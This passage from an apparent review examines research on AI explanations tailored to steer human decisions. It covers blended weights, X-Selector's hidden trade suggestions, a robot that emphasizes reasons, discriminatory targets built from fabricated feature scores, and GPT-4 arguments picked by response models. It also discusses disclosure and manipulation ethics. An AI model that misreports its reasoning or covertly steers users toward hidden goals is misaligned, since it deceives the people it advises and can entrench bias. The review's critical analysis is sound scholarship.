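People differ a good deal in how readily they take advice from a machine. Yang and colleagues found that alignment reduces those differences, making participants "more uniformly susceptible". They give no figure for this in the abstract, so the numbers here are invented. For example, four participants might agree with the AI in 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of cases when they see its real weights, and in 76%, 80%, 84% and 92% when the explanations match their own criteria. The average rises from 75% to 83%, and the gap between the most sceptical person and the most compliant one shrinks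 from 30 percentage points to 16.

In this example, agreement rises most among the sceptics, which is the natural way to read the finding. A plausible reason is that people who reject the AI's advice because its reasons look wrong lose that objection when the reasons look right, while people who would have followed the AI anyway can't agree much more than they already do. But part of the narrowing could be arithmetic, because agreement can't exceed 100% and almost anything that raises it will bring people closer together near that limit. The finding could also mean that the personal traits predicting who follows the AI at α = 0 do so less well at α = 1. The abstract doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

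A change in how much people vary in their agreement with the AI matters separately from a change in their average agreement. In a group with mixed attitudes to the AI, at least one person is likely to doubt a wrong prediction. If tailoring explanations mainly persuades the doubters, the group loses those objections, and an organisation that monitored only its average agreement rate would not notice the loss.

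### Objection, acceptance and disclosure

After the main phase, the researchers told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For the reoffending task, 71.8% objected. Participants found inaccurate aligned explanations much more acceptable for dating, though the slides give no percentages for dating or income. Yang and colleagues caution that the practice may be unsafe even when people accept it, because they may become less critical of the advice.

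Participants objected in the reoffending task even though tailoring had not detectably changed anyone's decisions there. They may have been thinking of what it could do to other people, or they may have minded that the explanation was false, whatever its effect.

Opinion on disclosure was less divided. In the high-stakes setting, 95.2% of participants called disclosure necessary and 64.7% wanted it to be mandatory. If the same participants answered both questions, at least 23.4% did not object to the adjustment but still called disclosure necessary, because 28.2% did not object and only 4.8% did not call disclosure necessary. Participants also expected disclosure in the tasks where they found the adjustment more acceptable. Yang and colleagues conclude that people's acceptance of the adjustment can't justify concealing it.

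That combination of views is consistent. Many newspaper readers accept sponsored articles but still want them labeled "advertisement", because the label changes how they read them. People who know that the software has adjusted an explanation can treat it as a restatement of their own views and look elsewhere for the AI's reasons, while people who don't know will take it as evidence about the AI. People can also approve of a practice in general, but they can't agree to it in their own case without knowing that it is happening.

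The percentages warrant some caution. Participants answered just after learning that the researchers had kept the adjustment from them, which could have strengthened their views. It is also easy to call disclosure necessary in a survey. In practice, if a hospital or court had to attach a notice to every explanation, its users might be less interested in reading the explanations.

The survey also leaves open what a notice should contain. "We have personalised this explanation" would warn readers without letting them recover what the AI did. The formula makes it clear what they would need. Rearranged, it gives

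$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}}{1-\alpha} \qquad (\alpha < 1)$$

In the invented example at α = 0.75, the displayed weight for marriage is 24 and the person's own weight is 12, so the AI's weight is (24 − 9) / 0.25 = 60. To work this out, readers would have to know both α and their own estimated weights, and no reader will do this calculation in the middle of a decision. At α = 1 the denominator is zero, so the AI's weights cannot be recovered. A designer who wants readers to be able to check the adjustment, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would do better to show the original explanation as well.

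This experiment doesn't show whether the adjustment would still raise agreement if participants knew about it, because they all learned of it too late to respond. The earlier income study in Baba's tutorial shows how the same estimates can be used openly. The screen puts two sets of weights side by side, labeled "Your criteria" and "Fair criteria". In the example, the participant had predicted a low income for a 50-year-old self-employed man with a professional degree, born in the Philippines, and was told that a fair judge would have predicted a high one. The participant could compare the two columns fact by fact, knowing which weights were their own.

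## Choosing explanations with a model that predicts the person's decision

Yang and colleagues decided in advance how far to tailor each explanation and then measured what people did. A designer can also start with a target decision and look for an explanation that will lead the person to it. This requires a *response model*, which is trained on past behaviour to predict what a person will decide after seeing a given explanation.

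To build one, researchers collect many past decisions, recording the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation each person saw. The explanations need to vary, because if everyone saw the same kind, the model can't learn what difference another kind would make. For a new case, the software runs the trained model on each candidate explanation and displays the one whose predicted decision comes closest to a target:

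$$\hat{e} = \underset{e \in E}{\arg\min}\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid c, e] - d^{*}\,\big|$$

Here $E$ is the set of candidate explanations, $c$ is all the other information given to the model about the case and the person, $\mathbb{E}[d \mid c, e]$ is the decision the model predicts on average after explanation $e$, and $d^{*}$ is the target decision.

Take the married manager from the income task, for whom the AI predicts over $50,000. The software has three candidate explanations, and the response model gives these (invented) predictions for one participant:

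| Explanation emphasizes | Predicted chance that the participant answers "over $50,000" |
|---|---|
| Marriage | 55% |
| Occupation | 72% |
| Education | 38% |

The software displays the explanation about occupation if the target is "over $50,000" and the one about education if the target is "under $50,000". The response model, the candidates and the AI's prediction are the same in both cases. The formula does not specify $d^{*}$, so a careful adviser could set it to the answer most likely to be correct, and a broker who earns a commission on each trade could set it to "buy".

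### A trading game with a hidden suggestion

*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) applied the method to a simulated stock market, in a system called X-Selector. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded shares in one Japanese company for 60 simulated days. Each day they looked at a price chart and entered a first order. They then saw an AI's forecast of the share price over the next five business days, along with some explanations, and entered a final order. The forecast gave the probabilities that the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or stay within 2%.

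Fukuchi and Yamada trained a second AI by trial and error to make money from the forecasts. Each day, it calculated what the participant should do. This suggestion, which participants never saw, was the target $d^{*}$.

X-Selector had nine explanations to choose from each day. Three were heat maps of the price chart, one for each possible outcome (a rise, a fall or little change), marking the parts of the chart that counted most towards that outcome. The other six were sentences by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The researchers had asked it for two sentences to justify each outcome, not to report how the forecasting AI had reached its answer. X-Selector could show or hide each of the nine explanations, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. It predicted the participant's trade under each combination and displayed the one predicted to bring the trade closest to the suggestion.

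In a preliminary experiment, 242 people traded without X-Selector. One group saw all nine explanations, and a second group saw only those for the outcome the AI rated most likely. The second group did better in a period when the AI's forecasts were right 75.0% of the time. The first group did better in a period when the forecasts were right 33.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing among three outcomes.

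X-Selector's effect also depended on how accurate the forecasts were. With the better forecasts, participants' trades matched the hidden suggestions more closely than in either of the earlier groups, and they generally made more money. Around day 16, for example, the price dropped steeply. Explaining only the most likely outcome gave participants arguments that the price would fall. X-Selector added arguments that it would change little, and Fukuchi and Yamada think this may have persuaded more people to sell. With the worse forecasts, X-Selector didn't bring participants' trades closer to the suggestions, and participants earned less than those who had seen all nine explanations.

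This evidence is thin. Only 39 people completed the first version and 35 the second, and Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests. The comparison groups came from the preliminary experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to X-Selector or the alternatives. Because everyone in a given version traded through the same 60 days, one unusual run of prices could account for much of the result.

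The response model was also weak. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.429 with what people did, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. The model took the date as an input and learned from earlier participants who had traded on the same simulated days. A real market never repeats a day, so a version for real trading would have to predict reactions to charts that nobody had traded on yet.

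Fukuchi and Yamada offer a hopeful explanation for the failure at 33.3%, suggesting that participants may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and chosen to ignore it. But the response model may have predicted people's decisions less accurately in that period. Ignoring the guidance also didn't help much, since the correlation between how closely people followed the suggestions and how much money they ended with was only 0.048.

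### A robot that stressed some of its reasons

X-Selector withholds some explanations, whereas Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, presented them all and varied only the emphasis. Participants watched videos of a small robot reading out the reasons for each outcome. To stress a reason, the robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up the rims of its eyes. The system used a model of participants' responses to choose which outcomes' reasons to stress, again to bring people closer to a trade they couldn't see. Participants had one million yen and 45 days to trade, and the forecasts were right 60% of the time.

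| How the researchers chose the emphasis | People | Average profit (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 36 | 7,900 |
| Always the likeliest outcome | 37 | 8,700 |
| At random, weighted by the forecast probabilities | 88 | 15,200 |
| Response model, with suggestions from a trained AI | 51 | 11,400 |
| Response model, with suggestions based on the next day's actual price | 53 | 26,300 |

The first three groups were in a preliminary experiment and the last two in a later one. Fukuchi and Yamada take the last row as proof that the concept works, but that version relied on knowing tomorrow's price, which no real system can do. The group using the realistic version earned less on average than the group shown random emphasis.

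Profits varied so much between people that neither comparison is conclusive. The standard deviations range from 28,200 to 43,400 yen. By a rough calculation, the perfect-foresight group's average profit was about 1.7 standard errors above the random-emphasis group's, short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The realistic version's shortfall was less than one standard error.

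In the realistic version, participants whose holdings more closely matched the suggestions tended to end with more money (a correlation of .85), which is unsurprising because the suggested trades would have earned 90,000 yen on their own. But some participants did roughly the opposite of what the AI suggested. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that these people may have come to distrust the robot because they felt it had wrongly guided them to buy. Its habit of stressing the same point may have made the guidance more obvious and the distrust worse.

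In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) sorted the 51 people in the realistic version into four groups by trading pattern.

| Group | People | Rank by closeness to the suggestions | Rank by earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Contrarian | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The Delayed group followed the AI more closely than the Cautious group but earned less. They bought when the suggestions favoured buying, but were slow to sell when the suggested holding dropped sharply around days 10 to 12 and 16 to 18. So following good advice late can be worse than following less of it, and a single agreement score doesn't measure this delay.

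The Cautious group's results are weak evidence of better judgment, though. They traded the least of the four groups, and anyone who bought as much as possible at the start and held it would have lost 32,500 yen, so staying out of the market was a good policy whatever the reason. The group also has only ten members, and the researchers defined it after seeing the results.

### Is this a nudge?

Fukuchi and Yamada defend this kind of steering as a nudge. They draw on libertarian paternalism, the idea that one may influence people towards better choices as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. Participants could place any order they liked, so they could decline to follow the AI if it went wrong. The researchers deliberately hid the suggested trade so that people would make up their own minds. Some selection is also hard to avoid, because showing every available explanation can overload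 the reader.

The last point is a good one, because any screen puts something first, and that has an effect even if the designer refuses to think about it. This leaves open whether freedom to choose otherwise is enough to make deliberate steering acceptable.

Fukuchi and Yamada cite the variety among the four groups as evidence that people stayed free. But their sorting method returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, and they asked for four. To show that steering didn't reduce variety, they would have needed a comparison with people who weren't steered. The preliminary robot experiment allows a crude comparison. Although people could still choose as they liked, their final results varied less with either simple kind of emphasis (standard deviations of 32,300 and 28,200 yen) than without emphasis (39,200 yen), and emphasis reduced the number of both top and poor performers.

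A deeper problem is that steering can affect more than a person's options. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, describes manipulation as changing someone's decisions through deception or trickery. This can alter the options people think they have or how they see those options. A defence based on freedom of choice addresses only changes to the options people think they have.

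The same paper gives the example of a supermarket that puts fruit and vegetables at eye level. It notes that the ethics of nudging is contested, and leaves the dispute aside. The shopper can see the whole shelf, and the position of an apple isn't a claim about apples, whereas an explanation is evidence about what to do. The robot is fairly similar to the supermarket, since participants heard every reason and could discount the arm-waving. X-Selector is less similar. When it left out the argument for a fall in price, participants had no way to know that the argument existed, so they couldn't choose to give it weight.

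*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The trading experiments partly fit this definition. Participants shared the broad objective of profit, but they didn't know which trade the software was moving them towards, and neither paper on the experiments mentions telling them that it was choosing or stressing explanations to do so. People can argue with a suggestion they can see, so hiding it doesn't obviously give them more autonomy. A screen could read "We suggest selling 300 shares, and we chose these explanations to persuade you" and still leave every option open. Fukuchi and Yamada note that their method would also work with the suggestion on display. It isn't known whether people would still follow it, but most of the participants Yang and colleagues surveyed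 wanted disclosure.

Freedom to refuse also protects people only if they can tell when to refuse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed choices with an AI agent and could pick any option. When the agent had a hidden incentive, they moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of financial cases, against 28.3% with a neutral agent. For emotional problems the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. These agents tried to mislead people in conversation, which is a much stronger influence than leaving out a heat map. The result shows that leaving every option open is weak protection against an adviser that steers people towards a bad one, though it doesn't show that X-Selector harms anyone. Fukuchi and Yamada concede that they haven't tested whether people steered by the robot could avoid the failures of a less reliable AI.

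They also propose adjusting the strength of the nudge to the person. The software might push the Delayed group harder when a decision is urgent, and ease off for the Contrarian group or for people who already trade well. This might well raise profits, but the system would then be measuring how much each person resists and setting the pressure accordingly. The nudge was justified by people's freedom to resist it, and the more that defence relies on their ability to resist, the less it can justify software that learns to overcome their resistance.

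### A discriminatory target and a beneficial one

Fukuchi and Yamada chose a target that they thought would help the participant. Li and Yin used the same general method with both helpful and harmful targets, and they changed the contents of the explanations instead of selecting from a fixed set.

Li and Yin used four tasks with two possible answers each. Besides the income and reoffending tasks, participants judged whether a short text was biased in one task and whether it was toxic in another. The AI models were right 76% of the time on the income task, 62% on reoffending, 79% on bias and 86% on toxicity. To collect training data, they recruited between 42 and 80 people per task and showed them the AI's prediction with LIME scores, SHAP scores, or versions of these in which they had randomly deleted or exaggerated some features. The resulting response models predicted people's decisions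 with an accuracy of 0.65 on the bias task and 0.74 to 0.79 on the others.

The software then searched for a set of feature scores that would lead the response model to predict the target decision. It changed the scores in small steps, keeping changes that made the target more likely, under a condition meant to keep their total in favour of the AI's prediction. The search started from random numbers rather than the LIME or SHAP scores and had no access to the AI model, so the finished explanation contained no information about the AI's reasons beyond the prediction itself. Yang and colleagues' blends, by contrast, kept some of the AI's real weights at every level except the last.

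An explanation can support the AI's prediction and still lead people to reject it, which it could do by making the case for that prediction look weak. If the AI predicts a high income and the software is selecting an explanation to make the participant disagree, the scores might total +1 instead of +31, with the longest bar pointing towards a low income.

For the harmful test, Li and Yin chose target decisions as if they wanted people to discriminate. In the income task, the target was "over $50,000" for every man and "under $50,000" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not" for every white one. When people judged whether a text was biased, the target was "biased" if the text leaned Democratic and "not biased" if it leaned Republican. When they judged whether a text was toxic, it was "toxic" if the text targeted white people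 and "not toxic" if it targeted black people. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases, whichever explanations they received.

Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap in error rates between groups. In the income task, a false positive means that a participant mistook a low earner for a high earner. If participants made this mistake for 30% of low-earning men and 18% of low-earning women, the gap would be 12 percentage points. Li and Yin measured the gap separately for false negatives, where participants mistook high earners for low earners.

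| Task | Effect of the discriminatory target, compared with LIME or SHAP |
|---|---|
| Income | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | Less fair on false negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | Marginally less fair on false positives (p < 0.1) |

Decisions therefore became significantly less fair on one of the two measures in three tasks, and there was weaker evidence of this in the fourth. Li and Yin don't report a significant change on both measures for any task, so their description of people as "easily influenced" is a little strong. Still, between 65 and 92 people per task saw these explanations, considerably more than in the trading experiments, and their decisions moved in the direction the software was meant to steer them.

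The helpful target was not the AI's prediction. Li and Yin used a published method, by Kerrigan and colleagues, for combining a person's independent decision with the AI's. Roughly, it starts from the AI's probability and adjusts it for how often people give a particular answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a high income at 60%, but the person's own answer is "under $50,000". Suppose also that people give that answer for 30% of high earners and 75% of low earners. The odds then change from 1.5 to

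$$1.5 \times \frac{0.30}{0.75} = 0.6,$$

which is a probability of about 38%, so the combined answer is "under $50,000". If the AI had started at 90%, the odds would have changed from 9 to 3.6, a probability of 78%, and the combined answer would have stayed with the AI. The combined answer is usually more accurate than the person or the AI alone. The software therefore pushed people towards the AI's prediction in some cases and away from it in others.

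With this target, participants were significantly more accurate in the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks than with LIME or SHAP. Accuracy didn't change significantly for toxic text, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The gains in the other three tasks are better evidence for steering than a rise in agreement would be, because participants made more correct decisions.

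However, the gain came from explanations that misreported the AI's reasoning. People were right more often without learning anything true about when to trust the AI, so they would have been no better prepared for decisions made without the steering. If the combined answer is better than the AI's, the operator could simply show it to people as the recommendation, instead of showing the AI's answer with an explanation that makes it look doubtful. Li and Yin had no group that saw the combined answer openly, so their results can't show that steering works better than this.

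### Altered explanations that looked normal

After the main task, participants rated the explanations on five-point scales. Those who had seen scores that started as random numbers gave about the same ratings as those who had seen LIME or SHAP for how well the explanations revealed the AI model's decision-making process. Li and Yin also found no significant difference in ratings of usefulness, whether the target was discriminatory or beneficial. With two exceptions, the same was true of ratings for how well the explanations fitted participants' own understanding, how easy they were to follow, how satisfying they were, and whether participants trusted the AI.

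Both exceptions were in the toxic-text task with the discriminatory target. Participants trusted the AI more with LIME explanations than with altered ones (p < 0.01), and they felt that LIME fitted their own reasoning slightly better (p < 0.1). This was also the task where the discriminatory target had the least effect. Perhaps people spot a strange reason more easily when they know the subject well, and most people can recognize an insult. This would fit the high accuracy in this task, but the evidence is one result out of many comparisons.

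The altered explanations didn't look especially inconsistent. Li and Yin calculated how closely the total of the scores tracked the AI's prediction. In the income task, the correlation was 0.88 for SHAP, 0.57 for the discriminatory version and 0.41 for LIME. A reader who checked whether the bars added up to the AI's answer would have found a worse match with LIME than with the discriminatory version, even though LIME is designed to be accurate.

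Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong, but the ratings support a narrower claim. No participant saw an altered explanation beside an original one, and the survey didn't ask whether anything seemed suspicious. People who knew that some explanations were false might have caught more of them. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that two ratings are equal. But users of a real system would be in much the same position as these participants, with one explanation, no original to compare it with and no warning. Their ratings of how well an explanation reveals the AI's process are no safeguard against tampering, and an organisation that relied on user feedback to find it would probably miss it.

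### Steering with a language model's arguments

The 2024 experiments used feature scores, heat maps and short texts. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used written arguments instead and did not invent scores. They asked the language model GPT-4 to write a short analysis of how each feature of a case might have contributed to the AI's prediction. In one analysis, GPT-4 described 10 years of education as "slightly below the threshold for high-earning positions", which makes a high income less likely. The researchers state that these analyses are GPT-4's interpretation and may not match the AI's real reasons.

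In a first experiment on income and reoffending, people who saw all the analyses at once, or one at a time in random order, were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Li and colleagues then trained a response model on data from the people who had seen the analyses one at a time. These people had clicked to agree or disagree after each analysis, so the model could use each click to update its estimate of what a person was thinking. For new participants, the software picked the analysis it predicted would move the person most towards the target, and stopped when no further analysis was likely to help. The target again combined the AI's prediction with a forecast of what the person would have decided alone.

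This second experiment had 447 participants for the income task and 397 for the reoffending task. In both tasks, people who received the selected analyses were significantly more accurate than people who received analyses in random order or in the order of LIME's importance scores. They also read fewer analyses per case, about 3.0 instead of 4.9 for income and 2.5 instead of 4.7 for reoffending. Their advantage remained when the researchers gave every group about the same number of analyses, so reading less doesn't fully explain it.

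The advantage over showing no analyses is less clear. In the income task, people who saw selected analyses were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's prediction (p < 0.001), but Li and colleagues list no significant rise for reoffending. Over-reliance fell in both tasks (p = 0.028 and p = 0.002). In the reoffending task, people with selected analyses made the same mistakes as the AI less often than people who never saw its predictions (p < 0.001), so the steering prevented some errors they would have made on their own.

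The software did this by choosing analyses that favored one side. In the income task, the first analysis supported the AI's prediction 66% of the time when the target matched that prediction, but only 5% of the time when the target was the opposite answer. One of the three analyses the software chose most often to get people to accept a prediction of "over $50,000" was that being male might make a high income more likely. Nobody had set a discriminatory target, but the response model had learned that this argument influenced people, and nothing in the search ruled it out. A good target therefore doesn't guarantee good arguments, so whoever runs such a system would have to check the arguments as well as the results.

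Li and colleagues call their method a "double-edged sword" and say that setting the direction of the nudge is relatively straightforward. They recommend monitoring decisions for unusual patterns and guarding the records of how people respond to AI advice, since anyone who holds them can train a response model. These measures would help against an intruder, but not if the operator, who normally has the records, chose a bad target. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and measures whether this reduces the shift in their beliefs.

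*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to training language models' explanations. Choosing which decision to steer people towards is still difficult. Li and colleagues warn that combining a person's decision with the AI's works less well the more correlated the two are, as they might be if developers trained the AI to imitate past human decisions. It also works less well when one is much more accurate than the other. They advise first collecting people's unaided decisions on a task to check that the combined answer is better before steering anyone towards it.

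## Why a familiar reason makes advice easier to accept

A response model can predict that a reason will persuade someone without explaining why. Researchers have proposed several causes, and whether tailoring is a good idea depends partly on which is right. People may accept familiar reasons because such reasons usually come with correct answers. In that case, a designer who inserts them artificially is exploiting a sensible habit and could make that habit less reliable. This is less of a concern if people simply like to see their own views repeated.

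### Checking the AI's reasons

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), the theoretical paper that Lai and colleagues drew on to interpret their greyed-out words, offers one account. LIME and SHAP scores come from the model alone, so someone who can already see the model's prediction needs some knowledge of their own to learn anything more about the right answer from the scores. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport but, unlike a human reader, can't judge whether the model is right to do so.

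People bring two kinds of knowledge. Intuitions about *relevance* concern which features should count, such as the view that race shouldn't affect a prediction of reoffending. Intuitions about *mechanism* concern how a feature should count, such as the view that more education makes reoffending less likely. Readers have nothing to object to in a reason that fits both.

To test this, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people for a version of the income task with an imaginary AI, whose predictions and explanations the researchers wrote. Each profile listed only age and education, and the explanation named one of the two as the key factor. The person in the profile was either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with a middle-school education, so age and education always suggested opposite predictions.

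Of the 136 participants who saw these ordinary labels, 70 said beforehand that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. These 70 would presumably expect the young graduate to earn over $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The table describes the four conditions for the young graduate, but the percentages also include the mirror-image cases for the older person.

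| AI's answer | Stated reason | Fit with these participants' intuitions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | Education | Expected answer, expected reason | 90.71% |
| Over $50,000 | Age | Expected answer, but youth should lower income | 83.57% |
| Under $50,000 | Age | Unexpected answer; youth does lower income, but should matter less | 25.00% |
| Under $50,000 | Education | Unexpected answer, and a master's degree should raise income | 22.14% |

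Most of the drop from about 91% to between 22% and 25% probably isn't an effect of familiar reasons, because in the bottom two rows the AI also gave an answer that participants would have rejected without any explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the top two rows as the proper test, since the predictions there are identical and only the reasons differ. The gap between those two rows is 7 percentage points (p = .017). With 70 people giving two answers each, that is ten answers out of 140, eight of them about the young graduate.

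Even this result is about people who probably agreed with the AI's answer anyway, and tailoring matters more in cases like the bottom two rows. Youth is a sensible reason for a low income and a master's degree is a baffling one, yet participants agreed with the AI in only four more answers out of 140 when the reason was youth. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison. Their design used only two features, so no explanation could combine an unwelcome answer with the participant's favourite criterion pointing the right way. The blends that Yang, Kagawa and Baba displayed could include more features, which may partly explain why they could raise agreement.

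The other 106 participants saw the same profiles without the labels. They might read that "feature A" was 0.85 and "feature B" was 0.13, which gave them little to compare with their own views. Chen and colleagues report that this group agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw ordinary labels (p < 0.001). They conclude that people without intuitions about a task tend to follow the AI. If so, knowing what the features mean mainly gives people reasons to reject the AI's advice.

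However, the appendix to the same paper lists the anonymised group's agreement for each of the eight kinds of case, and every figure is between 39% and 49%. Figures in that range can't average 70.64%. Their average is about 45%, which would reverse the finding. Unless the discrepancy has an innocent explanation, the comparison between the two groups is poor evidence either way.

### Expecting the AI to think as you do

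People may also start out assuming that an AI reasons as they do, and interpret its explanations accordingly. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) call this belief projection in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (this is a different Yang from the one in the blending experiment). They asked people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 photographs. The classifier had got 59 of them wrong, but participants who saw no explanation expected it to choose the correct label 73% of the time.

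The researchers interpret this as projection, since people can easily label such photographs themselves. But participants may have expected a computer to be accurate. When nearly everyone knows the right answer, people will make the same guess whether they expect the AI to agree with them or to be correct.

The theory is more distinctive about what happens next. Another set of participants saw a *saliency map*, an explanation that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. According to the theory, people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each label:

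$$P(c \mid e, x) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda(1 - s_c)}\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely the person thought the AI was to give image $x$ the label $c$ before seeing any explanation. $s_c$ is the similarity between the displayed explanation and the person's own explanation for that label, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly belief falls as similarity declines.

Suppose someone is 73% sure that the AI labelled a picture "toaster" rather than "quill", which is odds of 2.7 to 1. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.2 to what they would have highlighted for a toaster and 0.7 to what they would have highlighted for a quill. If $\lambda$ is 4, the odds are multiplied by $e^{-4(0.7-0.2)}$, or about 0.135. They fall to 0.37, so the person is now only 27% sure that the label was "toaster".

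Yang, Folke and Shafto measured these imagined explanations by having additional participants outline the important regions of each photograph. Across the images, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's guesses about the AI. This strongly supports the idea that people interpret an explanation by comparing it with their own.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to decide whether to take the AI's advice, so applying the results to advice is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one. When readers see an answer alongside the reason they would have given for it, they have some grounds to think that the AI works as they do. If they trust their own judgment, they will then trust the AI's more.

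In the same experiment, explanations improved people's guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong and slightly worsened them on photographs it got right. Projection had misled people about the mistakes, and an explanation unlike their own corrected them. The danger of a tailored explanation is that it would strengthen the projection whether or not the projection was accurate.

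### Taking a match for confirmation

A familiar reason can also make people surer of themselves. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović studied this in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022). At a public employment agency in a European country, counsellors rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw an algorithm's rating, kept or replaced it, and recorded their confidence in the final rating on a scale of 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that most influenced the algorithm's rating, as measured by SHAP scores.

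Wan and colleagues estimated the counsellors' shared decision rationale by finding the seven features that best predicted their final ratings, including age, past long-term unemployment and receiving a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of the seven appeared among the algorithm's six reasons for each person, and compared cases with at least four in common to cases with none. Features in common might make a case easier to judge even if nobody sees the reasons, so they subtracted the same difference in confidence at the centres without explanations. This left an extra 0.284 points of confidence where counsellors could see the matching reasons (p < 0.01). When the comparison was with cases that had up to two features in common, the extra was only 0.028. Where explanations with little or no overlap had a detectable effect, they lowered confidence, so part of the gap comes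 from unfamiliar reasons making counsellors less sure.

Familiar reasons can also make people more confident in rejecting advice, so higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean more agreement. In a second analysis, Wan and colleagues looked only at cases where the counsellor had overruled the algorithm. Confidence was again higher when the algorithm's reasons included features that typically led counsellors to raise or lower a rating, by 0.265 points when they had raised it and 0.099 when they had lowered it. For example, a counsellor might raise someone's rating because that person left school after ninth grade, then feel vindicated on seeing schooling among the algorithm's reasons, even though the algorithm took it into account and still gave a lower rating.

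Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In their example, two job applicants have equally good predicted performance, but one prediction is explained by a PhD and the other by an online course certificate. An employer who values PhDs will feel surer about the first applicant and may hire them.

Wan and colleagues describe the extra confidence as unwarranted, but they don't report whether counsellors were more often right when they felt surer. If an algorithm that has learned from thousands of cases relies on the same factors as an experienced counsellor, that is some evidence that those factors matter. An explanation fully tailored to a person's own reasons provides no such evidence, so anyone who takes it as a second opinion is counting their own opinion twice.

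The study's design also has weaknesses. The counsellors made their final ratings after seeing the algorithm's, so the rationale estimated from those ratings is partly the algorithm's own. The researchers also randomly assigned whole job centres but calculated significance from random draws of individual cases, which can make the evidence from six centres look much stronger than it is. They argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain a gap that grows with the amount of overlap.

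### Missed facts and different readings

The explanation can also affect why a person thinks they and the AI disagree. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, built a mathematical model of this. It distinguishes an *attention difference*, where the AI has noticed something the person overlooked, from a *comprehension difference*, where both have seen the same thing but interpret it differently. A lawyer who learns that she missed a clause in a contract can easily correct the mistake. A hiring manager who sees an employment gap as a warning sign, when the software gives it no weight, has to decide which judgment is better.

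Suppose a doctor and an AI check patients for two possible signs of an illness, a shadow on a scan and a marker in the blood. One sign always appears in ill patients and never in healthy ones, the other is unrelated to the illness, and nobody knows for certain which is which. The doctor picks the right sign with probability $p$ and the AI with probability $q$. The doctor and the AI can each miss a sign that is present, but they never see one that isn't there.

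In one example in the paper, 24.7% of patients are ill, and the meaningless sign appears in 23% of them. The doctor notices 81.9% of the signs that are present, the AI notices 91.6%, and $q$ is 77.5%. A fully rational doctor changes her answer from "healthy" to "ill" once the probability of illness reaches 50%.

For a case of each kind, suppose the doctor relies on the scan:

- *Attention difference.* She has seen neither sign and says "healthy". The AI also relies on the scan, and it has found a shadow there.
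- *Comprehension difference.* She and the AI have both seen the blood marker and no shadow. She says "healthy" because the scan is clear. The AI relies on the blood test and says "ill".

If we ignore the small chance that both of them missed the same sign, the odds of illness after she has seen the AI's reasons are

$$\text{attention: } 1.10 \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{q}{1-q} \qquad\qquad \text{comprehension: } 1.10 \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

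where 1.10 comes from how common the illness and the meaningless sign are. The only difference is that the doctor's own skill is upside down in the second formula. The full formulas give these probabilities of illness:

| | Doctor picks the right sign 85% of the time | Doctor picks the right sign 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention difference, before the AI's advice | 6% | 6% |
| Attention difference, after | 96% | 90% |
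| Comprehension difference, before | 21% | 36% |
| Comprehension difference, after | 40% | 62% |

The attention difference persuades both doctors, but it persuades the better doctor more because the new evidence is in the place she has good reason to trust. The comprehension difference persuades only the weaker doctor. With these numbers, it persuades doctors who pick the right sign less than about 79% of the time.

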